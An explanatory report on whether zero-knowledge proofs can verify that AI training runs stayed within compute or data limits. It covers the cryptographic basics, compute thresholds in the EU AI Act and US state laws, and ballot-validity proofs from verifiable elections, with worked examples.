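# Can zero-knowledge proofs show that an AI training run stayed within a compute or data limit?

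## Zero-knowledge proofs, training runs and the limits placed on them

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since the 1980s. In verifiable elections, for example, a voter encrypts a ballot and attaches a short proof that it contains a permitted vote, so anyone can check the ballot without learning the choice. More recently, researchers have started to build zero-knowledge proofs for AI training. Several governments now impose legal duties that depend on how much computation is used to train a model, while the companies that train the largest models keep their weights and data secret. A zero-knowledge proof that a company had stayed within a limit would let governments check compliance while the company kept its weights and data secret.

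### Statement, witness and relation

In a zero-knowledge proof, the *statement* is the public claim, the *witness* is the secret information that makes the claim true, and the *relation* is the fixed rule that determines which witnesses are valid for which statements.

In arithmetic modulo 77, only the remainder after division by 77 counts. The number 13 is a witness for the statement "15 has a square root", because 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15. The relation consists of all pairs (x, w) for which w² and x leave the same remainder. With a modulus this small, anyone can find 13 by trying every number. With a modulus of several hundred digits whose prime factors are secret, no published method for ordinary computers finds the root in a reasonable time, so a prover who knows the root has a reason to keep it secret.

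In the talk slides *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues describe the general form of a zero-knowledge proof. The prover claims to know a w such that f(w) = x, where f and x are public. Their example uses squaring for f, but they point out that f can be any function, including the entire training of a machine-learning model.

### How a prover convinces without revealing

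Someone who knows w, a secret square root of the public number x modulo n, can use a short exchange to show that they know it.

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends a = r² mod n. With r = 10 and n = 77, a is 23.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads the prover reveals r, and the verifier checks that r² gives a. On tails the prover reveals z = r × w mod n, and the verifier checks that z² gives a × x. Here z is 53, and both 53² and 23 × 15 leave a remainder of 37.

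An honest prover always passes, which cryptographers call *completeness*. *Soundness* means that a prover trying to prove a false statement will probably fail. If x had no square root, no prover could have correct answers ready for both heads and tails, so a cheat would fail each round at least half the time. The chance of a cheat passing forty rounds is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

*Knowledge soundness* is stronger than plain soundness: a prover who passes reliably must actually have a witness. The exchange has this property, because anyone who could rewind the prover and collect both answers for the same a could divide z by r and obtain w. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) illustrates the difference with the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. There are twice as many 257-bit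 inputs as there are outputs, so two inputs with the same output must exist, but a proof that they exist is not evidence that anyone has found them. Similarly, some data set that leads to a given set of weights may well exist whatever the developer did, but an auditor wants to know that the developer has one and used it.

The last property is *zero knowledge*. The verifier could have forged the whole conversation alone by tossing the coin first, choosing a random answer and then computing an *a* to match. The forgery looks exactly like a real record, so the verifier can learn nothing about *w* from a real one. The live exchange is convincing only because the prover had to send *a* before seeing the coin.

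Balan and colleagues distinguish proofs from arguments, as textbooks do but practitioners mostly don't. A proof is sound even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against one with realistic resources. Like most of the literature on AI, Balan and colleagues use "zero-knowledge proof" for both. Nearly all the systems that can handle large computations are arguments.

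The exchange above needs a verifier who is present to toss coins. That is awkward for an election, where millions of people may want to check a ballot years later, or for a training run that several regulators might want to examine. A non-interactive proof is a single message that anyone can check without questioning the prover. Provers usually construct one with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the coin tosses with a hash of the prover's messages.

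The square-root protocol also handles only one relation. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short, quickly checked proof that a prover can make for any computation written as *constraints*, which are algebraic equations that the witness must satisfy. Some SNARKs require a trusted setup, in which a third party or a group working jointly first generates unbiased public data. The security of every later proof depends on this data.

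### Commitments and Merkle roots

A proof about secret data needs a public object, such as a *commitment*, that fixes which data the proof is about. Balan and colleagues require the commitment to be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that its maker cannot later reveal different data that matches it. A simple way to make one is to hash the data together with a long random string and publish the result. Without the random string, anyone with a good guess about the data could hash the guess and compare it with the published hash.

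A developer could commit to its training data before a run starts and open the commitment to a regulator afterwards. Alternatively, it could keep the commitment closed and prove in zero knowledge that the data meet some condition. The commitment is binding, so the developer can't change the committed data later, but it could still have committed to the wrong data in the first place.

The standard tool for long lists is a *Merkle root*. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. To open an entry, the developer shows it along with the neighbouring hash at each layer, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. Doubling the list adds one hash to that path, so a list of 15.6 trillion entries needs 44 hashes, or about 1.4 kilobytes at 32 bytes each.

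### What happens in a training run

A model is a large array of numbers, its weights, together with a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Training starts from initial weights W₀, which are usually random, and changes them in many small steps. Each step has four parts:

1. The training program takes a *batch* of examples from the data. For a language model these are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
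2. In the *forward pass* the model computes its predictions for the batch, and the program measures how wrong they are.
3. In the *backward pass* the program computes, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would alter the error. The list of these values is the gradient, g.
4. In the *weight update* the program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the plainest version, Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηgₜ, where η is a small step size. The methods that developers use in practice also carry along running averages of earlier gradients.

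After T steps the program stops, and W_T is the trained model. The run is therefore one function made of T similar pieces, each taking the output of the previous one. A *proof of training* applies the scheme of Garg and colleagues to that function. The statement contains commitments to the data and the final weights, and a description of the procedure. The witness contains the data, all the weights and the random choices made during the run. This is conceptually no harder than the square root modulo 77, but the computation is far larger. A run on 15.6 trillion tokens with 16 million tokens in each batch takes about 975,000 steps, and every step updates every weight.

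The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For a language model with N weights (parameters) trained on D tokens, a standard estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4, because the program has to compute gradients for both the weights and the intermediate values that carry the error back from layer to layer. The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, and anything the developer had to recompute after a crash. In models that use only some of their weights for each token,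 N is the number of weights in use.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens. The estimate gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model dates from 2024 and is well behind the frontier, but it is a convenient running example because Meta published these figures. The leading developers no longer publish such figures for their newest models.

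Since C depends on the product of N and D, a developer can increase one and reduce the other without exceeding a compute limit. Within 10²⁶ FLOP, a model of Llama's size could train on about 41 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion. An auditor who could trust the developer's figures for N and D could roughly check such a limit with one line of arithmetic.

### Compute thresholds in law

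The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two thresholds now in use, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model whose training took more than this in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class with "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". This definition is wider than the multiplications and additions counted in 6ND.

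This part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, and regulators have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

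In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. Bertuzzi added that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, without a new law. The text consolidated on 27 July 2026 still has 10²⁵, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

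Three American states use a threshold ten times as high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. A developer with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish, and comply with, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, a training cost above $100 million, but the final version covers the same models as California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Illinois also uses 10²⁶. The New York and Illinois laws take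 effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

There is no federal counterpart. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold for reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill would suspend state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

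Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American one. Anyone can calculate its training compute because Meta published the inputs. When a developer keeps the inputs secret, regulators depend on the total it reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the UK and the US federal government and found that none had an independent technical means of checking reported compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) attributes this to the lack, so far, of any technical method that regulators could use to verify training.

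The state laws work in the same way. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits from 2028, but only for a "large frontier developer". A company meets that definition only if it has crossed 10²⁶ operations, so one that understated its compute to appear below the threshold would avoid the audit. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

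### Thresholds, caps and limits on data

All four laws set thresholds, and a developer that crosses one takes on duties but may continue training. A *cap* would forbid training beyond a certain size, and so far caps exist only in proposals. Ansari describes one by Ramiah and colleagues, in which tamper-proof chips would count operations and halt a run once it reached a set number.

Reporting thresholds and caps both need evidence that a total stayed below some figure, but the motives for cheating differ a good deal. A company that conceals compute or data to appear below a threshold avoids some reports and assessments, while one that does so under a cap gains a model that its honest competitors are not allowed to build. A method of proof that is good enough for a threshold could easily be too weak for a cap.

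A limit on data could take several forms. The simplest is a maximum amount, such as a number of tokens. No law currently sets one, but Annex XIII of the AI Act, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the size of the data set, "for example measured through tokens", among the criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model as a systemic risk. A limit could also exclude certain data, such as unlicensed copyrighted works or a list of dangerous biological texts. Or it could admit only permitted sources. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, a standard under which cameras and editing software attach signed records of origin to images. Those records can state whether the creator consents to AI training, so a rule could admit only files whose signed record gives that consent.

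Can a developer prove to an auditor, without revealing the weights or data, that a training run stayed within a stated compute or data limit? If so, how much computation would the proof require, and what would the auditor still have to take on trust?

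## How a voter proves that a secret ballot is valid

Election systems already use zero-knowledge proofs, though about something far smaller than a training run. According to Kraavi and Willemson's *Proving vote correctness in the IVXV internet voting system*, Josh Cohen (now Josh Benaloh) and Michael Fischer proposed the first mathematical proofs of vote correctness in 1985. In their scheme the organiser could still decrypt every ballot, but later designs split the decryption key among several trustees so that none could read a vote alone. In 1997 cryptographers published a non-interactive version of the proof for ElGamal encryption, and it is still the most common approach in systems that add up encrypted votes.

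### Adding votes that nobody has seen

In these systems a ballot is a list of numbers, one for each candidate. The voter's device encrypts each number separately. After voting closes, election officials combine all the encrypted numbers for each candidate into one encrypted total. The trustees decrypt only these totals, never an individual ballot. Cryptographers call this *homomorphic tallying*.

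But officials can't see what they are adding. A voter with altered software could encrypt 50 for one candidate, or −3 for a rival, and the ciphertext would look like any other. The total might not reveal the fraud either. A ballot with 50 for one candidate and −49 for another adds up to one vote, so the number of votes would still match the number of voters.

Officials therefore need evidence about each ballot before they add it. Huber, Küsters and colleagues, in *ZK-SNARKs for Ballot Validity*, define the permitted votes for an election in which each voter may choose one of n candidates:

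C = {(v₁, …, vₙ) : every vᵢ is 0 or 1, and v₁ + … + vₙ is 0 or 1}.

A sum of 0 means the ballot is blank. Both conditions are necessary because the ballot (50, −49, 0) has a permitted sum but forbidden entries, and (1, 1, 1) has permitted entries but gives the voter three votes.

### Exponential ElGamal

Most systems with homomorphic tallying use an encryption scheme called exponential ElGamal. It works modulo a large prime p and uses a number g whose powers repeat every q steps. As a small example, if p = 23 and g = 2, then q = 11, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

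| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Multiplying two of these powers adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, with exponents taken modulo 11. Readers can check all the arithmetic below against this table.

The table also makes it easy to recover an exponent from its power, which must be infeasible in a real election. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source voting toolkit, started by Microsoft, in which p has 4,096 bits and q has 256. At that size, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the exponent in a reasonable time.

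To set up an election, the trustees choose a secret key d and publish h = gᵈ. Here d = 3 and h = 8. To encrypt a vote v, the voter's device picks a random number r and computes two values:

α = gʳ and β = gᵛ × hʳ.

Suppose the vote is 1 and r is 4. Then α = 2⁴ = 16. Since 8⁴ leaves a remainder of 2, β = 2 × 2 = 4, and the ciphertext is (16, 4).

To decrypt the ballot, the trustees raise α to the power d, which gives hʳ, and divide β by the result. In the example, 16³ leaves a remainder of 2, and 4 / 2 = 2 = g¹, so the vote was 1. As in a commitment, the random number r stops anyone from finding the vote by trying every possible vote.

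Multiplying ciphertexts adds the votes inside them. If a second voter encrypts 0 with r = 2, the ciphertext is (4, 18). Multiplying the two ciphertexts entry by entry gives (64, 72), or (18, 3) modulo 23. The trustees compute 18³ = 13 and 3 / 13 = 2 = g¹, so the total is 1. They have to find this exponent, but it can't exceed the number of ballots, so they can look it up in a table that a computer can easily handle.

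A vote of −3 works equally well in this arithmetic. It puts g⁻³ into the ciphertext, and the total falls by three.

### Proving that a ciphertext contains a given vote

Suppose the voter doesn't mind revealing the vote and only wants to prove that the ciphertext contains a 1. If it does, then β / g = hʳ, with the same exponent r as in α = gʳ. If the ciphertext contains anything else, β / g is h raised to a different exponent. The voter needs to prove that the two exponents are equal without revealing r.

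David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published a way to do this in 1992.

1. The voter picks a fresh random number k, called a nonce, and sends A = gᵏ and B = hᵏ.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and q − 1.
3. The voter sends the response s = k + c × r, modulo q.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ = A × αᶜ and that hˢ = B × (β / g)ᶜ.

An honest voter passes both checks because gᵏ⁺ᶜʳ equals gᵏ × (gʳ)ᶜ, and the same holds for h. A single response s has to satisfy both equations, which is how the proof shows that the two exponents are equal.

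This protocol has the same structure as the square-root protocol, but with q possible challenges instead of two. If a voter could answer two different challenges c and c′ after sending the same A and B, with responses s and s′, then (s − s′) / (c − c′) would be an exponent that fits both α and β / g. No such exponent exists when the claim is false, so a cheating voter can answer at most one of the q challenges, and one round is enough when q is large.

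As with the square-root protocol, anyone can forge a record of the exchange by working backwards. Here the forger picks c and s first, then solves the two checking equations for A and B. The next step uses such a forgery.

### One real branch and one simulated branch

For a secret ballot, the voter must prove a weaker statement, that the ciphertext contains 0 or 1, without revealing which. Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers published the standard construction in 1994 in *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols*. Their method lets a prover show that they know solutions to some of the problems in a list without revealing which ones. For a ballot, the list has two entries, "the vote is 0" and "the vote is 1".

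The voter runs two Chaum–Pedersen proofs side by side, one for each possible vote. The voter completes the proof for the actual vote honestly and forges the other by choosing its challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to a total supplied by the verifier, so once the voter has chosen one, the other is fixed.

For the ciphertext (16, 4), which contains a 1, the steps are as follows.

1. *Simulate the 0-branch.* The voter picks the challenge c₀ = 5 and the response s₀ = 7, then solves for the first messages. A₀ = g⁷ / α⁵ = 13 / 6 = 6, and B₀ = h⁷ / β⁵ = 12 / 12 = 1. The first messages are (6, 1).
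2. *Start the 1-branch honestly.* The voter picks the nonce 5 and computes A₁ = 2⁵ = 9 and B₁ = 8⁵ = 16. The first messages are (9, 16).
3. *Obtain the total challenge.* After seeing all four first messages, the verifier sends 9.
4. *Answer.* The challenge left over for the 1-branch is c₁ = 9 − 5 = 4. The response is s₁ = 5 + 4 × 4 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11.

The verifier confirms that 5 + 4 = 9 and checks two equations for each branch. The 0-branch uses β itself, since g⁰ = 1, while the 1-branch uses β / g = 2.

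| Branch | Equation | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | g⁷ = A₀ × α⁵ | 13 | 6 × 6 = 36, or 13 |
| 0 | h⁷ = B₀ × β⁵ | 12 | 1 × 12 = 12 |
| 1 | g¹⁰ = A₁ × α⁴ | 12 | 9 × 9 = 81, or 12 |
| 1 | h¹⁰ = B₁ × (β / g)⁴ | 3 | 16 × 16 = 256, or 3 |

Suppose a dishonest voter encrypts 2 with the same r, which gives (16, 8). Both claims are false, so the voter has to simulate both branches and commit to both challenges before learning the total. The two challenges add up to only one of the eleven possible totals. With a 256-bit q, the chance of success on each attempt is about one in 2²⁵⁶.

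The vote stays secret only if observers can't tell the real branch from the simulated one. In the real branch, the first messages are 9 = g⁵ and 16 = h⁵, with equal exponents. In the simulated branch, they are 6 = g⁹ and 1 = h⁰, with different exponents. With numbers this small, someone can use the table of powers to compare the exponents and identify the 0-branch as the false one, but they could also use it to find the trustees' key and read the vote directly. At full size, telling the branches apart is as hard as telling an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.

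### From one number to a whole ballot

In a real election, the voter's device computes the total challenge by hashing the first messages (the Fiat–Shamir transform). In the example, the hash would have been 9. In the draft specification of the web-based voting system Helios (2012), the hash also covers the ciphertext, the question number and a fingerprint of the election, which ties the proof to one place on one ballot. Earlier versions of the software hashed much less, which was a security flaw.

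The device attaches one such proof to each candidate's ciphertext and one more for the sum, so a ballot with ten candidates needs eleven proofs. To make the last proof, the device multiplies the voter's ciphertexts, which gives an encryption of the sum. The random number in this product is the sum of the random numbers in the separate ciphertexts, so the voter has the witness. On a two-candidate ballot made of (16, 4) and (4, 18), the product is again (18, 3), an encryption of 1 with randomness 6.

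These proofs are short because a verifier can recompute the first messages from the challenges and responses, so the device needs to send only the four numbers c₀, s₀, c₁ and s₁. In ElectionGuard, these numbers take up 1,024 bits, compared with 8,192 bits for the ciphertext. More compact proofs exist, but Benaloh and colleagues kept this one because they wanted an election-checking program to be "a reasonable project for a first class in programming". Six independent verifiers were available when they wrote.

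Helios and Belenios, another online system, use these proofs for single-choice elections. ElectionGuard has been used in several small public elections, starting in February 2020 in Fulton, Wisconsin, where 398 people voted. In the November 2023 municipal election in College Park, Maryland, it encrypted the votes of all 1,468 voters, and the MITRE Corporation checked the record with its own software immediately afterwards. Democrats in the US House of Representatives have also used ElectionGuard to elect their leaders.

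Computation becomes a concern at larger scale. Benaloh and colleagues report that an audit system meant to handle up to a million ballots needed about 1,000 processor cores to encrypt ballots fast enough. The work is easy to divide among cores, though, because each ballot is independent.

The proof gets longer as the permitted range grows. Proving that a number lies between 0 and 100 takes 101 branches, one real and 100 simulated. Ranked ballots are even harder to prove valid, because the points a voter gives to one candidate limit what the others can receive. Cryptographers have usually designed a new proof for each voting rule of this kind.

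### A general-purpose proof for the same ballot

Huber and colleagues tested whether a SNARK could replace all these special designs. They chose Groth16, a widely used SNARK with very short proofs. The public statement contains the encrypted ballot and the election key. The witness contains the vote and the random numbers. The relation requires that encrypting the vote with these random numbers gives the encrypted ballot, and that the vote belongs to the permitted set.

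Each part of the rule becomes a list of constraints. Requiring an entry v to be 0 or 1 takes one constraint, v × v = v, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. One more constraint covers the sum of the entries, so the rule for a ten-candidate election needs eleven constraints.

Recomputing the encryption takes far more constraints. Raising a number to a random power of full length takes 5,084, and the device has to do this twice for every candidate, so a ballot with ten candidates needs over 100,000. Nearly all the constraints are used to connect the secret vote to the public ciphertext, rather than to check the vote itself.

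On an ordinary desktop computer, a proof with 100,000 constraints took 4.46 seconds to make, and one with five times as many constraints took five times as long. The proof was always smaller than a kilobyte, and checking it took about 7 milliseconds whatever the size of the computation.

Complicated voting rules added very little to the work of proving a ballot valid. Huber and colleagues invented a rule under which the first entry must equal the product of the second and third, and it needed just two extra constraints. Proofs took longer for Condorcet voting, in which a ballot compares every candidate with every other. The rule itself still added little work, but the ballot for ten candidates contains a hundred ciphertexts, and the proof took most of a minute.

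The SNARK has two drawbacks that the 0-or-1 proof avoids. The voter's device must first download a key file, which is about 162 megabytes before compression for 100,000 constraints. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup for each relation, and someone who runs the setup dishonestly can produce valid-looking proofs for invalid ballots. Huber and colleagues conclude that a specialised proof may be preferable where one exists.

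Estonia's internet voting system doesn't use validity proofs. It shuffles the ballots and then decrypts them one by one, so an invalid vote can't corrupt the total. But without a proof, an invalid ballot can still reach decryption. According to Kraavi and Willemson, this happened for the first time during the 2024 European Parliament election.

Officials can discard an invalid ballot, but they can't safely publish it. *Proving Vote Correctness in the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Kraavi, 2024) describes a coercer who forces someone to vote for a made-up candidate number. If that number later appears in the published results, the coercer knows that the victim obeyed and didn't vote again. Officials therefore withhold invalid ballots, and the public has to trust an auditor's word that the software didn't reject any valid ones.

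Kraavi and Willemson propose that voters prove their candidate number lies in the permitted range when they submit the ballot. Their prototype took about 40 to 170 milliseconds to make a proof on a laptop, depending on the settings, and they calculate a proof size of about 1.6 kilobytes. They added the checks to the election servers in a load test aimed at 40 ballots a second. The servers kept up, with slightly more database errors than before. The highest rate in a real Estonian election so far is 12 ballots a second.

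### What the proof leaves to the rest of the system

A validity proof shows that an encrypted ballot contains a permitted vote. A trustworthy result also depends on who cast the ballot, whether it is still in the ballot box, whether it contains the vote the voter intended, and whether the trustees announced the right total.

An insider could add a thousand extra ballots with valid proofs, so voters also need a way to check that the ballots came from eligible people. Helios can include a hash of the voter list in the fixed description of the election, but it also offers an open-registration mode without this hash. ElectionGuard leaves eligibility to the ordinary public records. In many places the names of those who voted are public, so observers can compare the number of names with the number of ballots and look for invented people. Inspectors of AI training would similarly need a register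 of chips. Where the voter list is secret, Benaloh and colleagues consider it very difficult for outsiders to rule out extra ballots.

**The public record.** Verifiable elections publish all the encrypted ballots on a *bulletin board*, usually a web page. The board has to show everyone the same ballots. Otherwise an administrator could show each voter a version that includes that voter's ballot, while counting from another version that leaves some ballots out. ElectionGuard assumes everyone sees the same record, and a proof about a single ballot can't establish that they do.

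ElectionGuard gives each voter a confirmation code, a hash of the ballot's ciphertexts, so they can check their ballot by looking for the code in the published record. An election can also chain the codes, so that each one depends on the previous code from the same machine. Anyone who later changes a ballot then has to change all the codes that follow, and any voter holding one of those codes could notice.

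A corrupted device could encrypt a vote for the wrong candidate and attach a valid proof, and the voter couldn't tell from the ciphertext. In ElectionGuard, the device must therefore issue the confirmation code before the voter tells it whether to cast the ballot or *challenge* it. If the voter challenges it, either the device reveals the randomness it used to encrypt the ballot or the trustees decrypt the ballot later, so the voter can check what it contained. A challenged ballot never counts, because its content is no longer secret, so the voter starts again with a new one.

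Challenges are only likely to expose altered ballots if enough voters make them. In Fulton, voters challenged four ballots. If the machines had altered one ballot in ten at random, four random challenges would have had only about a 34% chance of catching an altered one. Officials also counted the paper ballots by hand, which gave better evidence. The hand count differed from the encrypted tally by one vote until a recount found a paper ballot in the wrong pile.

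The device must also be unable to predict which ballots will be challenged. Otherwise, a rigged device could encrypt only those ballots correctly. Benaloh and colleagues report that some users of the toolkit wanted voters to announce their challenges in advance, or wanted to drop challenges altogether.

The trustees could announce a false total, so they have to prove that they decrypted correctly, which they can do with another Chaum–Pedersen proof. To decrypt the combined ciphertext (18, 3), they computed 18³ = 13. They prove that the same secret exponent leads from g = 2 to h = 8 and from 18 to 13. Anyone can then do the final division and read off the total of 1.

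With this proof, the trustees and the administrator can't fake the evidence for the tally, even if they all collude. If enough of them colluded, they could still break the secrecy of the votes by decrypting individual ballots with the key. Observers of the ElectionGuard deployments found this protection of secrecy weak in practice, because the trustees mostly followed the organisers' instructions blindly, on equipment the organisers had supplied.

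### Why the proof works so well for ballots

For ten candidates, the witness consists of ten bits and ten 256-bit random numbers, only about 320 bytes in all. In ElectionGuard, the device derives all the random numbers from one 32-byte secret, which it erases once the voter casts the ballot. The proof covers every step of the encryption, and a desktop computer can generate it in a few seconds even with a general-purpose SNARK.

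Everybody also knows before voting starts what a valid ballot is. ElectionGuard requires a *manifest*, a file that lists the contests, the options and the number of options a voter may select. The software hashes this file into every proof, so a proof made under one set of rules fails under another. Helios similarly lets the administrator freeze the election, after which nobody can change the questions. This prevents voters and officials from changing the rule after a ballot is filled in, whether to admit the ballot or to exclude it. Applying the rule takes no judgement, because it tests whether a number is 0 or 1.

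Officials also count the votes by multiplying the same ciphertexts that the proofs refer to, so a voter can't prove one ballot valid and submit another. The Estonian proposal needs an extra step because its range proof doesn't refer directly to the encrypted ballot. Estonia encrypts its ballots modulo a 3,072-bit prime, while the range proof that Kraavi and Willemson chose runs most efficiently on elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematical group. The voter's device therefore makes separate commitments to the candidate number on the curve and adds a proof that they contain the same number as the ballot. With the faster curves, checking this extra proof took about 20 of the 31 milliseconds needed to verify a ballot.

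Finally, an election can have a complete list of eligible voters, and officials count only their ballots. Officials don't need to know what else a voter has encrypted, because a ballot the voter never submits doesn't affect the result.

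## What a proof about a training run can be made to say

To prove that a training run "used less than 10²⁶ FLOP", a developer first has to turn that phrase into a relation between committed values. There are at least three ways to do so. The relation could concern a total that the developer has written down, the chain of steps that leads to the final weights, or the final weights alone. These options differ enormously in how much computation the proof takes and in what an auditor learns from it.

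### A total that the developer has committed to

The cheapest option is to commit to a total F and prove that it doesn't exceed the limit L. If Com(F; r) stands for a commitment to F made with the random string r, the relation is

{((c, L), (F, r)) : c = Com(F; r) and 0 ≤ F ≤ L}.

The left-hand bracket holds the statement and the right-hand one the witness.

The developer can prove this with the same 0-or-1 proofs that voters use. Suppose the unit is 10²⁴ FLOP, so that the American threshold is 100 and Llama 3.1 405B comes to 38. The developer writes 38 in binary as 0100110 and the unused 62 as 0111110. It commits to each of the fourteen digits separately, using commitments that combine as encrypted votes do, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. Seven binary digits give a number between 0 and 127, so neither number can be negative. The verifier combines the commitments, weighting each by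 its digit's place value, and a Chaum–Pedersen proof shows that the two numbers add up to 100. The whole proof takes about as much work as a ballot with fourteen candidates.

An auditor who accepts the proof learns that the developer committed to a number no greater than 100. A developer that really used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP can commit to 38 and produce an equally valid proof, because the relation does not refer to a data centre.

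Voters also choose the numbers in their ciphertexts, but this isn't a weakness in an election because the number is the vote itself. If a voter encrypts a 1 and casts it, officials count a 1. A FLOP total, however, measures something that happened elsewhere, so it can be false.

If the architecture, batch size and number of steps are public, anyone can calculate the total compute, as with Llama. Several designs for proofs about training publish much of this information. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) hide the weights and the data but reveal the architecture, and *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) treats the learning algorithm and its settings as public. When all the figures are public, an auditor can check the arithmetic without a proof but still needs evidence that the figures come from the run that produced the model.

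### A chain of steps that leads to the weights

According to Policharla's (2024) summary in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg and colleagues want a proof of training to let a company show, without revealing its data or model, that the data set has certain statistical properties, that the company trained the model on that data set, and that it answers customers' queries with the same model.

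In the formal definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, the developer commits to the randomness used in training as well as to the data and the model.

For gradient descent, the training algorithm unfolds into T steps. Let P be the training procedure, Wₜ the weights after step t, sₜ the running averages that the update rule carries along, and Bₜ the batch for step t. With a compute counter Fₜ added, the statement consists of P, T, the limit L and three commitments: c_D to the data, c₀ to the initial weights and c_T to the final weights. The witness contains the data, the weights and running averages at every step, and the random strings in the commitments. The relation holds if all of the following are true:

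1. The commitments c_D, c₀ and c_T open to D, W₀ and W_T.
2. For every t from 1 to T, the batch Bₜ consists of entries of D, chosen as P prescribes.
3. For every t, (Wₜ, sₜ) = Step(Wₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, Bₜ), where Step is the forward pass, backward pass and weight update in P.
4. F₀ = 0, Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + φ(P, Bₜ) for every t, and F_T ≤ L.

Here φ is a formula for the number of FLOP in one step. By the usual estimate, a 16-million-token step of a Llama-sized run adds 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Such a run would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after about 2.57 million steps, and the developer could then no longer satisfy condition 4.

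The proof requires a very large amount of computation for large networks, nearly all of it for condition 3. The counter adds very little. Peigné and colleagues, who include one in their proposal, estimate that it takes one addition and one comparison per step. The counter is most useful when the architecture is secret, as in their design, because outsiders then can't do the multiplication themselves.

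The developer doesn't have to fix T in advance. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the prover commits to the current model after each step and attaches a short proof that covers the whole run so far. If such a proof included a counter, it could give a regulator an up-to-date bound during training.

Someone still has to choose the formula φ, and the 6ND estimate and the EU's definition already count different operations. Computation that the formula omits does not add to the counter, however many chips it used. The proof therefore bounds the formula's result, and a regulator would have to decide how closely that result should match the computation the hardware performed.

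### Why the proof doesn't rule out other work

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) state in *ZKBoost* that, under knowledge soundness, a prover who produces a valid proof must "know" a data set that matches the commitment and a model trained on it. With the longer relation above, the prover must also know a complete chain of weights whose counted compute is within the limit.

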